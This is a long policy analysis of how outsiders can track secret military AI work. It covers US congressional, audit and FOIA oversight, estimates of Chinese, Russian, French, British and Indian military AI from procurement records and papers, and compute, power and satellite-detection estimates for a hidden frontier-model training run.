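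Judging by the senators' letter on Anthropic and OpenAI, the administration had probably not given even well-placed members of Congress a clear account of how it decided its responses to new models. Kirsten Gillibrand, who led the letter, sits on the Intelligence and Armed Services committees, and Mark Warner is vice chair of the Intelligence Committee. Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026) called the responses "haphazard". The senators asked which officials made the decisions, what legal powers they used and how companies could appeal. They wanted an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

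In the letter, the senators asked about changes to a model that officials request from a company "formally or informally", and how the administration records such requests. If officials persuaded a company to weaken its public model's hacking ability but kept access to the original, the government would have a hidden capability without training a model itself. The senators' question isn't evidence that this has happened, but a written record would make it much easier for an investigator to find out.

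### Reports that defence laws require

Congress also uses the yearly National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defence policy, to demand information about AI. The fiscal 2024 act requires the Department of Defense to notify the defence committees when it changes its policy on autonomous weapons. The fiscal 2025 act added a yearly report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. These reports should help Congress learn when a weapon is close to use, but they might not cover software that analyses intelligence or writes code for cyber attacks.

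The fiscal 2026 act is more relevant to frontier models. It required the department to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026, led by the deputy defense secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee's job includes forecasting how advanced AI will develop, examining whether it could lead to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people), and studying what adversaries are doing. Its report to the defence committees is due by 31 January 2027.

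The same act created a team to develop common methods for assessing the AI models the department uses. Its work could eventually give Congress comparable test results from different parts of the department, which would be harder to exaggerate than success stories from separate offices. Neither body has to reveal a special access programme to the public, and the steering committee's members may not all have access to the same programmes. If the committee's public findings are vague, readers will learn little from that about whether a secret model exists.

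### Auditors and inspectors general

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal spending and programmes for Congress. It has staff with security clearances who can examine classified defence work. If an agency withholds records, the GAO can usually sue, but not over activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. It therefore often has to negotiate with intelligence agencies for access.

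In late 2026 the GAO reviewed ten military and intelligence AI projects. That is a small sample, since the GAO reported in 2022 that the Department of Defense had counted at least 685 AI projects, not including classified ones. An audit of ten can find recurring problems in how agencies buy or test AI, but it can't be used to estimate how many secret projects there are, because auditors choose from projects they know about.

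An inspector general can investigate waste, illegality and abuse inside one department or agency, and often has better access there than the GAO. Employees can bring a complaint to the inspector general without taking a secret to a reporter. If the complaint concerns a serious intelligence matter, it can go through the inspector general to the congressional intelligence committees. If a small unit used a powerful model illegally, such a complaint would probably be the most realistic way for Congress to find out.

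The defense secretary can stop the department's inspector general from investigating some sensitive operations and intelligence matters, but must then explain why to Congress. The president can also replace inspectors general. In January 2025 Trump dismissed at least 17, including the Department of Defense's. A federal judge later found that he had broken the law but didn't reinstate them. An inspector general who has seen predecessors lose their jobs may be slower to open a difficult investigation, and outsiders won't know which investigations were never opened.

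Private auditors will also see unreleased models, but for a different purpose. Companies that signed the administration's AI accord agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Those auditors will examine the companies, and a company such as Anthropic can't see how classified users apply its model, so its auditor presumably can't either.

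### Courts and freedom-of-information requests

Courts can force more disclosure than most overseers, but only when someone brings a suitable case, and people are unlikely to sue over a secret model they have never heard of. A judge can read classified evidence in private, but the government can invoke the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out of a case, which sometimes ends it. Anthropic's lawsuits made useful facts public because the company had an open quarrel with the department, enough money to fight and direct knowledge of how its model reached classified networks.

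People can request records under the Freedom of Information Act without being in a dispute with the agency. But agencies can withhold properly classified material and companies' trade secrets, and in some cases they can refuse to say whether a record exists. The CIA doesn't have to search many of its operational files. A refusal is therefore a weak clue, because an agency can give the same answer to protect a secret or to hide that it has none.

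The act should be more useful for getting the rules on testing than the test results. Hickok writes that people can't use it to get the benchmark's criteria or results. This is probably right in practice, because both are likely to be classified. But the order doesn't repeal the act, and the White House says the framework is unclassified. The Treasury, NSA and CISA helped design the framework, and all three are subject to the act. They could still withhold trade secrets or internal advice, but they would have trouble withholding the whole document as classified. The Intercept's lawsuit over AI contracts shows that persistent requesters can get hundreds of pages, even if officials black out much of the text.

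Hickok also objects that the order gives the GAO no role. This is a fair criticism, but Congress can ask the GAO for an audit without the president's permission. The greater obstacle may be political. Once Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027, the administration's critics will have committee chairs who can call hearings and issue subpoenas, though they will still have no right to publish the classified answers.

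### The Super Intelligence Office

The department sometimes reveals less without classifying anything new. Before the renaming, the Chief Digital and AI Office's *Leadership* page named at least eight officials, including the directors of Maven and the War Data Platform and deputies responsible for combat and intelligence work. By 24 November 2026, only Cameron Stanley, who runs the office, and his principal deputy, Andy Mapes, were still on the redesigned site.

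An anonymous source told Vincent that Army Colonel Molly Solsbury was no longer running Maven, less than four months after her appointment was reported, and that several other senior jobs were vacant. Spokespersons did not say how the office was now structured.

Stanley promised continuity and described the new name as "a clear signal" of the department's direction. Neither point explains why leaders' names were missing. The simplest explanation may be that the office was reorganising and had fewer leaders to list. Savan Kong, a former Department of Defense official who now runs an AI company, accepted that new teams reorganise, but told Vincent that who runs Maven "isn't a minor detail". Companies, troops and members of Congress need to know whom to hold responsible when the software fails.

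The missing page is poor evidence of a secret breakthrough, because removing names from a website is easy and the office's main programmes were already public. But its absence does make other secrets harder to find. A reporter who knows that an office has a deputy for intelligence work can look for that person's speeches, budget requests and job advertisements. The department has released an organisation chart of the office, dated February 2025, through its freedom-of-information reading room. Requesting the current chart would be an easy way to find out whether the office has become more secretive or just has vacancies.

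## Estimating China's and other states' military AI from outside

China publishes nothing like the line-by-line budget requests, audits and court filings that outsiders use to study American military AI. Its official defence budget for 2025 was about 1.78 trillion yuan, roughly $245 billion. The breakdowns it has released divide the money only into personnel, training and equipment, and AI spending could be in any of the three. Analysts also disagree about the total. CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* covers a Washington consultancy's estimate from December 2026 that China now spends more on equipment than the United States. Such comparisons depend heavily on how analysts adjust for lower Chinese prices.

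No overall figure shows how much military spending goes to AI, so outsiders have to start from small pieces of evidence, such as a single purchase, a research paper or a photograph of a drone.

### Procurement notices

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), posts notices of many of its purchases online. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has built the largest public collections of these notices.

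McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, studied 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from January 2023 to December 2024. They searched for AI-related Chinese terms, then classified each notice twice, once by keywords in its title and once with an OpenAI language model. A person settled any disagreements between the two methods. Their broad definition of AI covered drones, data processing and hardware that "may" enable AI, and the title keywords included "data", "server" and "software". Much of this, like much of the Pentagon's "AI and autonomy" budget line, is not what most people would call AI.

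About three-quarters of the notices gave a value. Those contracts totaled $535.5 million over two years, or about $256,000 each. If the rest were for similar amounts, the whole set would be worth about $365 million a year. In 2021, CSET estimated the PLA's AI spending at more than $1.6 billion a year. That estimate extrapolated to purchases researchers couldn't see, while the newer figure counts only visible ones, so the difference almost certainly doesn't mean that spending fell by three-quarters.

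The researchers looked closely at the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts.

| Type of supplier | Number | Known value of contracts | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Companies reporting no state ownership | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

Nearly three-quarters of these suppliers are apparently private, which press accounts tend to emphasise, but state-owned companies won about 63% of the work by value. The military electronics group CETC led them with 90 contracts. The most successful private supplier, iFlytek Digital, won 20, including one for a speech-processing and translation system. About 1,200 other organisations won one contract each. The study didn't classify most of them, so the type of supplier is unknown for roughly 40% of the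 contracts.

The study also found that all three groups won slightly over 60% of the contracts they were listed as bidding for, and presented this as a sign that state companies face real competition. This is weak evidence because the notices name at most three bidders and the calculation covers only organisations that had already won at least twice.

The notices also do not show clearly how fast the buying is growing. The researchers found 1,039 notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 from the same months of 2024, a rise of 20% (the paper gives 16%). The number may have risen because the PLA bought more AI, published more of its purchases, or put fashionable words in more notice titles.

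In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined an earlier stage, when a unit describes what it wants. They collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the same two years, translated them with a language model and read many of them, checking the Chinese originals. PLA units wanted software to predict political unrest, find ships and submarines, make and detect deepfakes, and test encryption. One unit requested a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most budgets were small, and many buyers wanted results within three to six months, which suggests they were seeking prototypes. The researchers found no requests for major weapons.

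There were over three times as many requests as awards. The two studies selected their documents differently, and the PLA may not publish every award, so the difference doesn't mean that two-thirds of the projects failed.

Neither collection includes classified notices. A company that does well in public tenders can also be invited to bid for contracts that the public never sees, so a known supplier's most sensitive work is likely to be missing. The requests that Probasco and colleagues used are no longer online, and the researchers didn't cite individual documents because the material was sensitive, so others would have to ask them for the evidence. The removals could mean that the PLA has become more secretive, or only that it takes down old tenders. In either case, a future study that finds fewer notices won't show that the PLA is buying less.

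### Military-civil fusion and guidance funds

Military-civil fusion is the Chinese government's policy of getting the armed forces and the civilian economy to share technology, people and money. Hu Jintao introduced the term in 2007, and Xi Jinping made the policy a much higher priority. According to The Decoder, the government offers technology companies subsidies and tax breaks to adapt their products for military use. Registered military suppliers also gain prestige and a chance at contracts that can pay better than civilian ones.

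China's military-civil fusion policy may have brought in many of the new suppliers, but McFaul and colleagues couldn't tell whether it did. Two-thirds of the private companies they examined were founded after 2010, during an enormous expansion of China's technology industry, so many would probably have existed anyway. CSET's 2021 study had found that most of the PLA's AI equipment suppliers were young private companies, and that many had received people, equipment, information or capital from the state. Officials have used the term "military-civil fusion" less in recent years, so an analyst who counted mentions might wrongly conclude that the government had given up the policy.

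Some of the capital comes through government guidance funds. A central or local authority starts a fund with public money, raises more from state banks, state companies and private investors, and has managers buy shares in companies in industries it wants to develop. By early 2020, officials had set up more than 1,700 of these funds with a combined target of about 11 trillion yuan, or $1.55 trillion. They had raised less than half of that, and funds don't necessarily invest all they raise. More recent funds include an AI fund of about 60 billion yuan, set up in 2025, and the 344-billion-yuan third phase of the national chip fund.

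China's government guidance funds have had mixed results. The chip fund backed Yangtze Memory, which became a serious competitor in memory chips, but in 2022 investigators detained several people connected with the fund on suspicion of corruption. Nobody outside the government has a reliable figure for how much guidance-fund money reaches military AI. Most guidance-fund money goes to civilian industry, so counting all of it as military spending would be a bigger mistake than leaving it out.

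Companies that these studies classify as private are not necessarily independent of the state. A former designer of fighter aircraft founded the drone maker Sichuan Tengden in 2016, and two regional governments soon made large investments in it. Tengden later sold a combat drone, the TB-001, to the PLA Rocket Force. McFaul and colleagues still count Tengden among the companies without state ownership, because they rely on what companies report about themselves. iFlytek Digital left its parent company, iFlytek, in 2021, but its new owners were iFlytek executives.

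### Papers, patents and military writings

Military researchers publish a surprising amount, but a paper may describe only a laboratory test or an idea. In 2024 Reuters found a paper on ChatBIT, a military question-answering model that Chinese researchers had built by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 13B. The researchers claimed that it performed about 90% as well as GPT-4. According to Tom's Hardware, they didn't explain how they had tested the model or say whether it had been used in the field. A small model can come close to a much larger one on a narrow set of questions, so the claim could be true even if ChatBIT is much less capable than GPT-4 in general.

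Patents are better evidence of what engineers are working on than of what they have built. A patent doesn't require a working product, and Chinese local governments long paid companies and universities to file patents, which inflated the numbers. China also has a system of secret defence patents. A count of public patents can therefore overstate how much is being invented and still miss the most important inventions.

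PLA journals and official publications are useful for learning what officers want. China's 2019 defence white paper described war as moving towards "intelligentized" forms, meaning ones built around AI. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, describes PLA experts who want large models to speed up decisions and help commanders understand a battle. Probasco and colleagues add that the PLA sees such software as a way to make up for its officers' weaknesses. But an army that doubts its officers' judgement may also have trouble training them to notice when the software is wrong.

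| Evidence | Chinese example | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Research paper | ChatBIT | Military researchers adapted a public model |
| Request for bids | Control of more than 80 aircraft | A unit wanted the system |
| Contract award | iFlytek Digital's translation system | A supplier agreed to provide it |
| Repeated sightings | TB-001 flights near Japan and Taiwan | The drone is in service |

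Even when observers see a system, they can't be sure how much its software does. The TB-001 drone flies well enough for reconnaissance, but a photograph can't show whether an algorithm or a person on the ground is choosing its route. Parades reveal even less, because observers can't tell how well the vehicles navigate on their own or whether they all work. This was true of the large range of unmanned aircraft, submarines and ground robots that China showed in Beijing in September 2025.

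### DeepSeek and other open models

DeepSeek is a Chinese company that releases the weights of its models, so anyone with enough hardware can run them. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of PLA procurement documents from about six months of 2025 that called for tools based on DeepSeek. Private companies won most of the contracts. Reuters, in a report in BusinessWorld, independently found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen, but it couldn't verify every tender in Jamestown's set. Both counts indicate that parts of the PLA wanted DeepSeek.

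*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, 2026) describes several requests in more detail. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui wanted a training range for cyber operations that would connect to DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack". In August another unit wanted a DeepSeek system for translation, document writing, flight-path analysis and image comparison. A PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which US export rules restrict, to use with "DeepSeek-70B" and a Qwen model in research on electromagnetic and infrared signatures. DeepSeek-70B was probably a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained further, so a model with a Chinese name can be built on an American one. Sixteen chips are enough to run or fine-tune models of that size, but training a frontier model takes thousands.

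Chinese military authors praise DeepSeek for working on less advanced domestic chips. Jamestown cites their claims that DeepSeek uses about 40% less energy in training than "GPT-4-class" systems and is one-eighth of GPT-4's size, but these numbers are doubtful because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size or energy use. Jamestown also summarises experts who thought DeepSeek's R1 model was too large for small vehicles and recommended the "more compact" V3. DeepSeek built R1 from V3, and the full models are the same size, so somebody probably confused V3 with one of the company's smaller models.

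Other PLA authors were more critical, reporting unstable answers, including over-aggressive assignment of targets, and tests too small to support firm conclusions. Their doubts make it easier to believe that the PLA was seriously testing the models and not just repeating a political slogan. Jamestown calls adoption "nascent". Recorded Future (2025), a security company, was also cautious, judging that the PLA had "likely procured" generative AI for intelligence work and that the PLA and the defence industry had "very likely" adapted foreign and Chinese models.

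A PLA unit can download DeepSeek's weights and run them on a closed network without the company's knowledge. Closed American models may also be contributing to Chinese military AI. Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, reports that Chinese military researchers used OpenAI and Anthropic models to train AI for defence. In a press release translated by CSET, Beijing rejected a related US accusation that Chinese AI companies trained their models on the outputs of American ones.

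All of this is good evidence that the PLA adapts commercial models. As with the Pentagon's purchases, it is also some evidence that the PLA does not widely use a much better state model, but it doesn't show whether a small secret unit has one. McFaul and Bresnick write that, to their knowledge, commercial laboratories, rather than the government, build China's most capable models.

Chinese companies also have models they haven't released. In The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec says this gives outsiders "limited visibility", and that the gap with American models could be smaller or larger than it seems. The article puts the public gap at three to seven months. A secret Chinese model could therefore be clearly better than DeepSeek's and still be behind the public frontier. Chinese regulators can also see some models early,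 because companies must pass a security assessment before offering many chatbots to the public. The assessment deals largely with forbidden content, and nobody has shown that it gives the PLA a head start.

### US assessments and Beijing's reply

The US Department of Defense can use intercepts, satellites and human sources that academic researchers don't have. In its most recent annual report on Chinese military power, issued on 23 December 2025, the department called China's military buildup "historic" and said it had left the American homeland increasingly vulnerable (Noury, 2025, *China's military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says*). The finding that attracted most attention concerned a conventional missile with a range of up to 8,000 km, according to The Tribune's *Chinese military threat grows, according to Pentagon report* (2026).

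The report is more useful for missiles than for AI. It covers events only through the start of 2025, and nearly everything known about the PLA's use of DeepSeek dates from after that period. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January of that year. Satellites can also detect a missile more easily than a model running in an existing data centre.

China's foreign ministry rejected the report, saying the Pentagon had distorted China's defence policy to find a pretext for keeping American military supremacy. The Pentagon does have a motive to distort, since a stronger China helps justify a bigger budget. But the ministry offered no figures that would let outsiders check the claims.

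The US intelligence agencies published a newer assessment in March 2026. The Cipher Brief quotes it as calling China "the most capable competitor" in AI and saying that Beijing aims to replace the United States as the global leader by 2030. The first is a judgement about the present and the second is about a goal, so neither estimates what the PLA has in service.

### Russia, France, Britain and India

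Russia keeps close to a third of its federal budget secret, but the war in Ukraine has given outsiders a source they lack for China, because Ukrainian specialists take apart the drones Russia fires at their country. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, with a small Nvidia computer that could help it find targets without a radio link. Ukraine has a reason to publicise such discoveries because it wants tighter controls on Western electronics, but it also has the hardware as evidence. The computer shows that the drone could run a small image-recognition model, but not how often the model picks the right target.

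A weapon shown in a parade may not work reliably in the field. Russia showed the Uran-9, a robotic armoured vehicle, on Red Square in May 2018. Weeks later, reports emerged that a Russian defence institute had found serious faults in the vehicle during its trial in Syria, including repeated loss of contact with its operators.

There is much less evidence about Russian language models for military use. Sberbank and Yandex have built capable Russian-language models, but their published models have been well behind the frontier, and sanctions make advanced chips harder to get. A secret Russian frontier model therefore seems unlikely. Russian intelligence agencies could use commercial or open models cheaply and secretly, but the evidence is too poor to judge how much they do.

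France is unusually open about its military AI computing. In 2024 it created a defence AI agency, AMIAD, with a planned budget of about €300 million a year, and ordered a classified supercomputer for it. The armed forces ministry has also signed an agreement to use models from the French company Mistral, and it could use the supercomputer to adapt them to secret data. AMIAD's budget would also have to cover staff and other projects, which would leave little money for training a separate frontier model.

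In its 2025 defence review, Britain promised more than £1 billion for a "digital targeting web" to connect sensors and weapons by 2027. That figure doesn't show how much will go to AI. Britain is also one of the clearest foreign examples of a government with early access to AI models. Its AI Security Institute, part of the science ministry, tests some American companies' models before release, but that doesn't show that British spies can use those models for operations.

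Evidence about India's military AI comes mostly from government announcements. The defence ministry set aside about 1 billion rupees (roughly $12 million) a year for AI projects, and in 2022 it presented 75 AI products for defence. That list is a reasonable guide to what India has tried to build, but without test results or the numbers in service, it doesn't show how good the products are.

### Where outside estimates go wrong

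The most common mistake is to treat ambition as capability. Xi can order the PLA to modernise, a professor can describe a battle run by algorithms, and a unit can ask for software to control 80 aircraft, all before anybody has a working system. The mistake is especially tempting when several documents describe the same goal, even though ten articles about drone swarms may all be based on one speech.

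Analysts can also exaggerate China's advantages by contrasting Chinese plans with American delays. The Cipher Brief contends that China can put its technology sector to work for the military "tomorrow", while the United States "has to pass a bill first". Procurement records don't fit this claim very well, because Chinese companies have to bid and many requests exclude firms less than three years old. The Pentagon also needed no new law to sign agreements with eight AI companies in May 2026.

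Translation causes smaller errors that can change the meaning of a purchase. *Jiqun* can mean a swarm of drones or a cluster of computers. *Tuili* can mean "reasoning" or "inference", the ordinary process of running a model, so a request for a *tuili* server may be for plain hardware rather than a machine that reasons. *Wuren* means "unmanned", not "autonomous", since a person may be steering the vehicle remotely. Probasco and colleagues guarded against these errors by going back to the Chinese text, which a newspaper working from an English summary usually can't do.

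Many sources also benefit when the threat looks large. Recorded Future sells intelligence about threats. The *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) comes from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to look for national security problems in trade with China. McFaul and Bresnick use their procurement examples to argue for tighter limits on chip exports. Their documents may be genuine, but examples chosen to support a policy can't show how common such purchases are. McFaul and Bresnick also admit that they can't measure how much the PLA uses American chips.

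Others gain if the threat seems small. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips. But his company would lose sales under stricter controls, and the requests for H100s show that at least some PLA units wanted to rely on them.

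## Checking whether a secret frontier model is feasible

A state that secretly trained a model beyond the public frontier would need chips, electricity, money, researchers and data. Outsiders can estimate how much of each it would need, and then ask whether anyone could hide a project of that size.

### A training run the size of Grok 4

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, had the largest training run with a public estimate. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing used for AI, estimates that the run took about 5×10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as multiplying two numbers.

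Suppose a state wanted to match that run with H100s, the Nvidia chips that many AI companies relied on in 2024. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second (more exactly, 989 trillion) at a precision common in training. It spends much of its time waiting for data, so assume it manages 40% of that. The state allows 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

- Each chip does 9.89×10^14 × 0.4 × 8.64×10^6 ≈ 3.42×10^21 FLOP.
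- The run needs 5×10^26 ÷ 3.42×10^21 ≈ 146,000 chips.
- At 1.4 kilowatts per chip with cooling, the site needs about 205 megawatts (MW).

The power figure comes from *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), which assumes 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight chips and adds 10% for cooling and other overheads. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) gives a similar estimate of about 130 MW for 100,000 H100s. The run would need about a quarter of the power used by the city of San Diego, which averages about 800 MW.

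Renting the chips at about $2 an hour would cost roughly $700 million. Buying them would cost about $6.6 billion, at the roughly $45,000 per H100 that Berg and Ho's figure for computing power per dollar implies. The purchase would be about 8% of the fiscal 2026 request for the National Intelligence Program. The rent would be less than 1%, which a classified budget could absorb fairly easily.

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million chip-hours and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, and cost $490 million. The example above takes 351 million chip-hours. To finish in 246 million, each H100 would have to average 57% of its maximum speed, which is high for such a large cluster, or do some of the work at a lower precision, where it runs faster. Epoch AI acknowledges that its numbers depend largely on vague public statements by xAI, so a gap of this size isn't surprising.

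| Assumption changed | H100s needed | Power |
|---|---|---|
| None | 146,000 | 205 MW |
| Chips at 30% use | 195,000 | 273 MW |
| Chips at 50% use | 117,000 | 164 MW |
| 200 days | 73,000 | 102 MW |
| One year | 40,000 | 56 MW |
| Epoch AI's 246 million chip-hours, in 100 days | 102,500 | 144 MW |
| 1.5×10^26 FLOP (a speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4) | 44,000 | 61 MW |
| Ten times Grok 4 | 1.46 million | 2,050 MW |

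The final run is also only part of the work, because engineers first test ideas in many smaller runs, some of which fail. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* puts OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. The 2025 figure is about 18 times the estimated cost of Grok 4's final run. A state laboratory with less experience would probably have to experiment more, unless it hired people who had already trained such a model.

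### Catching up with late 2026

A state that matched Grok 4 in December 2026 wouldn't be ahead of AI companies, since Epoch AI extrapolates that they will have announced about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027.

The training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued after Grok 4, the largest training runs would use about ten times its compute by December 2026, or about 5×10^27 FLOP. This is an extrapolation, and with Epoch AI's range of four- to sixfold annual growth, the multiple could be from 7 to 13.

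Newer chips reduce the number of chips and the power needed. Nvidia's B200 does about 2.25 times as many operations a second as an H100, so about 64,000 of them could do the original Grok 4 run. Epoch AI compares sites in "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s that would have the same total speed. By its figures, the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, needs about 0.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent before cooling, compared with nearly 1.3 for an actual H100.

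In late November 2026, the largest AI site known to Epoch AI was Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by xAI's successor, SpaceXAI. It had 1.475 million H100-equivalents and 1,246 MW of power for its computers. At 40% use, it could repeat the Grok 4 training run in about ten days, and a run ten times as large would occupy the whole site for about 99 days. So a state that wanted to get ahead by using more computing than the companies would need something like the world's largest known AI site for three months, or several smaller sites working together.

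A secret project would also have to keep up with the frontier. The computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, and a site on the scale of Abilene takes about two years to build. If the trend held, by the time a state finished a copy of today's largest site, the largest site would have about eleven times the capacity of that copy. A government might build faster, since xAI built its first Colossus cluster in just over four months.

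### How many chips $29.5 billion would buy

The Pentagon's unfunded AI Arsenal request includes $29.5 billion for data centres, chips and supercomputers. That would buy about 656,000 H100s at $45,000 each. If a fifth of the money went on buildings and other costs, as Berg and Ho assume, the rest would buy about 524,000.

Costs at real sites lead to similar estimates. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) estimates a total capital cost of $9.0 billion for 199,000 H100-equivalents, or about $45,000 each including the building. At that price, the request would buy about 652,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI (2025) also gives a typical cost of $29 billion per gigawatt of facility power, so the request would pay for roughly one gigawatt.

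That is about 4.5 times what the Grok 4 example needs, so the department could do a run of that size and leave most of the machines free for other work. The run of 5×10^27 FLOP would occupy 656,000 H100s for more than seven months. The department also plans to spread the machines over several centres and use them for many users at once, so a single run would get much less than the full capacity.

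### Researchers and data

OpenAI credited well over 200 people for GPT-4, and people with experience building such models mostly work for companies. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told the House science committee that the people who build and test the most capable models are "almost entirely outside government".

An American project would also have to get security clearances for its researchers. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* notes that a standard background check can take months or even years, and that by some measures nearly half of top AI researchers are originally from China. A secret project might therefore be unable to hire many of the people it wanted most. Government pay is a smaller obstacle, because a contractor could employ the staff.

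If 200 well-known researchers left their jobs and stopped publishing within a few months, colleagues would notice. A single researcher who stops publishing is very weak evidence of a secret project, because the most likely explanation is a new job at a large AI company, and those companies now publish less of their work.

Data is easier to collect discreetly, since a state can copy much of the public web without attracting attention. The state may also have intercepts, satellite images and records of cyber operations that no company can get. But developers also improve their models with feedback from millions of users and difficult tasks written by paid experts. A secret model would have few users, so its makers would have to pay more people to do this work or train the model on another model's answers.

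### What outsiders could notice

Chip sales can be traced because so few companies make the parts. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) those chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest patterns. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, which leaves 4.5 million without a known owner. A secret run on 146,000 chips would use only 0.7% of the total, so this accounting can't rule one out by itself.

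A large site also needs a connection to the power grid or its own generators, and in most democracies it needs permits. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that a site like Abilene takes a few thousand construction workers. Even workers who don't know what a model is could mention that they spent a year installing cooling equipment.

Satellite images can then show how the site grows. Epoch AI estimates a site's power by counting and measuring the cooling equipment in an image, since nearly all the electricity that computers use ends up as heat. If it knows the number and type of chips, it uses a more reliable method and multiplies the number of chips by their power use. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) says that about 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Early in November the institute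 put Colossus 2 at 946 MW and ranked it second, so its estimate rose by almost a third in a few weeks. Errors of this size hardly matter for judging whether a huge site exists.

Observers have much more trouble finding out what the computers do. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that even with a perfect analysis of a site, "we may still be in the dark about who uses it". *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the cloud company CoreWeave and the defence contractor Leidos announced a plan to run CoreWeave's AI cloud for US intelligence and defence inside buildings accredited for closely held secrets. The public won't know what workloads the service runs. A state could train a secret model at a publicly known site, so even a search that found every hidden building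 could miss it.

### How well observers can find an undeclared site

Most studies of detection come from people who want to know whether countries could enforce a treaty on AI. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), of the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, asked how small a site has to be before each detection method stops working. They combined published data on chips, buildings and power use with results from Joshua Clymer's satellite-image classifier, and did not search for hidden sites themselves.

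Researchers have concluded that observers can find most sites with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which use about 10 MW, if nobody has tried to hide them. Sites of that size usually have large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers, but the computers need only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a small building with a row of cooling towers looks unusual from above. A site with about 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same sort of cooling as a supermarket or a hospital.

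Clymer's classifier recognised every site above 10 MW and missed all four below it. Four sites are a small sample, and recognising a data centre in a picture is easier than finding one in a whole country. The United States has roughly six million commercial buildings, so a classifier that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would produce about 6,000 false leads to check. Epoch AI, which works from news, permits and imagery, considers sites under 100 MW harder to find. This higher threshold can be consistent with Clymer's because it concerns finding sites rather than recognising them in pictures.

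Electricity records also produce false leads. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate, with 70% confidence, of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and note that a single American cryptocurrency mine can use up to 500 MW. A steady load of 200 MW would give investigators a reason to look at a site, but it wouldn't show that the site was running an AI project.

Koopmanschap and Barten think observers couldn't fully rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents that a state deliberately hid, though 100,000 would be difficult to hide. They get a rough upper limit on a secret project's size from the 4.5 million chips not traced to a company. Of these, 1.12 million are attributed to China and many of the rest probably belong to small but known companies, which leaves roughly a million unaccounted for. That is about seven times what the Grok 4 example needs, but a secret project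 would be near that limit only if one owner had nearly all the missing chips, which is very unlikely.

The estimate has several weaknesses, most of which Koopmanschap and Barten admit. The 10,000 figure depends on a single open study, and they treat concealment only briefly. Intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites than academics can, so the Chinese government might still know about a US project that American bloggers missed.

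Other studies add methods that depend more on cooperation. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) suggest that suppliers' records and inspections could expose sites that satellites miss. They also warn that developers are getting better at training across many smaller clusters, which makes it less useful to search for one huge building. However, a very scattered project would involve more people who might talk. Scher and Thiergart rate spies, leaks and whistleblowers as highly feasible sources of evidence. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) describe ten methods and possible ways to evade each, so an inspector would want to use several at once.

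Governments may resist the most effective checks. According to an article in War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, if the United States and China agreed to declare large training runs in advance, each additional check could expose valuable secrets. No such agreement was in force in late 2026, so outsiders had no right to inspect anything and relied on satellites, company records and leaks.

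### Smaller secrets need far less

Fine-tuning a model takes a tiny fraction of the computing needed to train a frontier model. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word). Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights on a billion tokens of secret reports would therefore take 6 × 7×10^10 × 10^9 = 4.2×10^20 FLOP, less than a millionth of the Grok 4 run. Sixteen H100s, the number that the Chinese military laboratory asked for, could do this in about 18 hours, and the work would not be visible from space.

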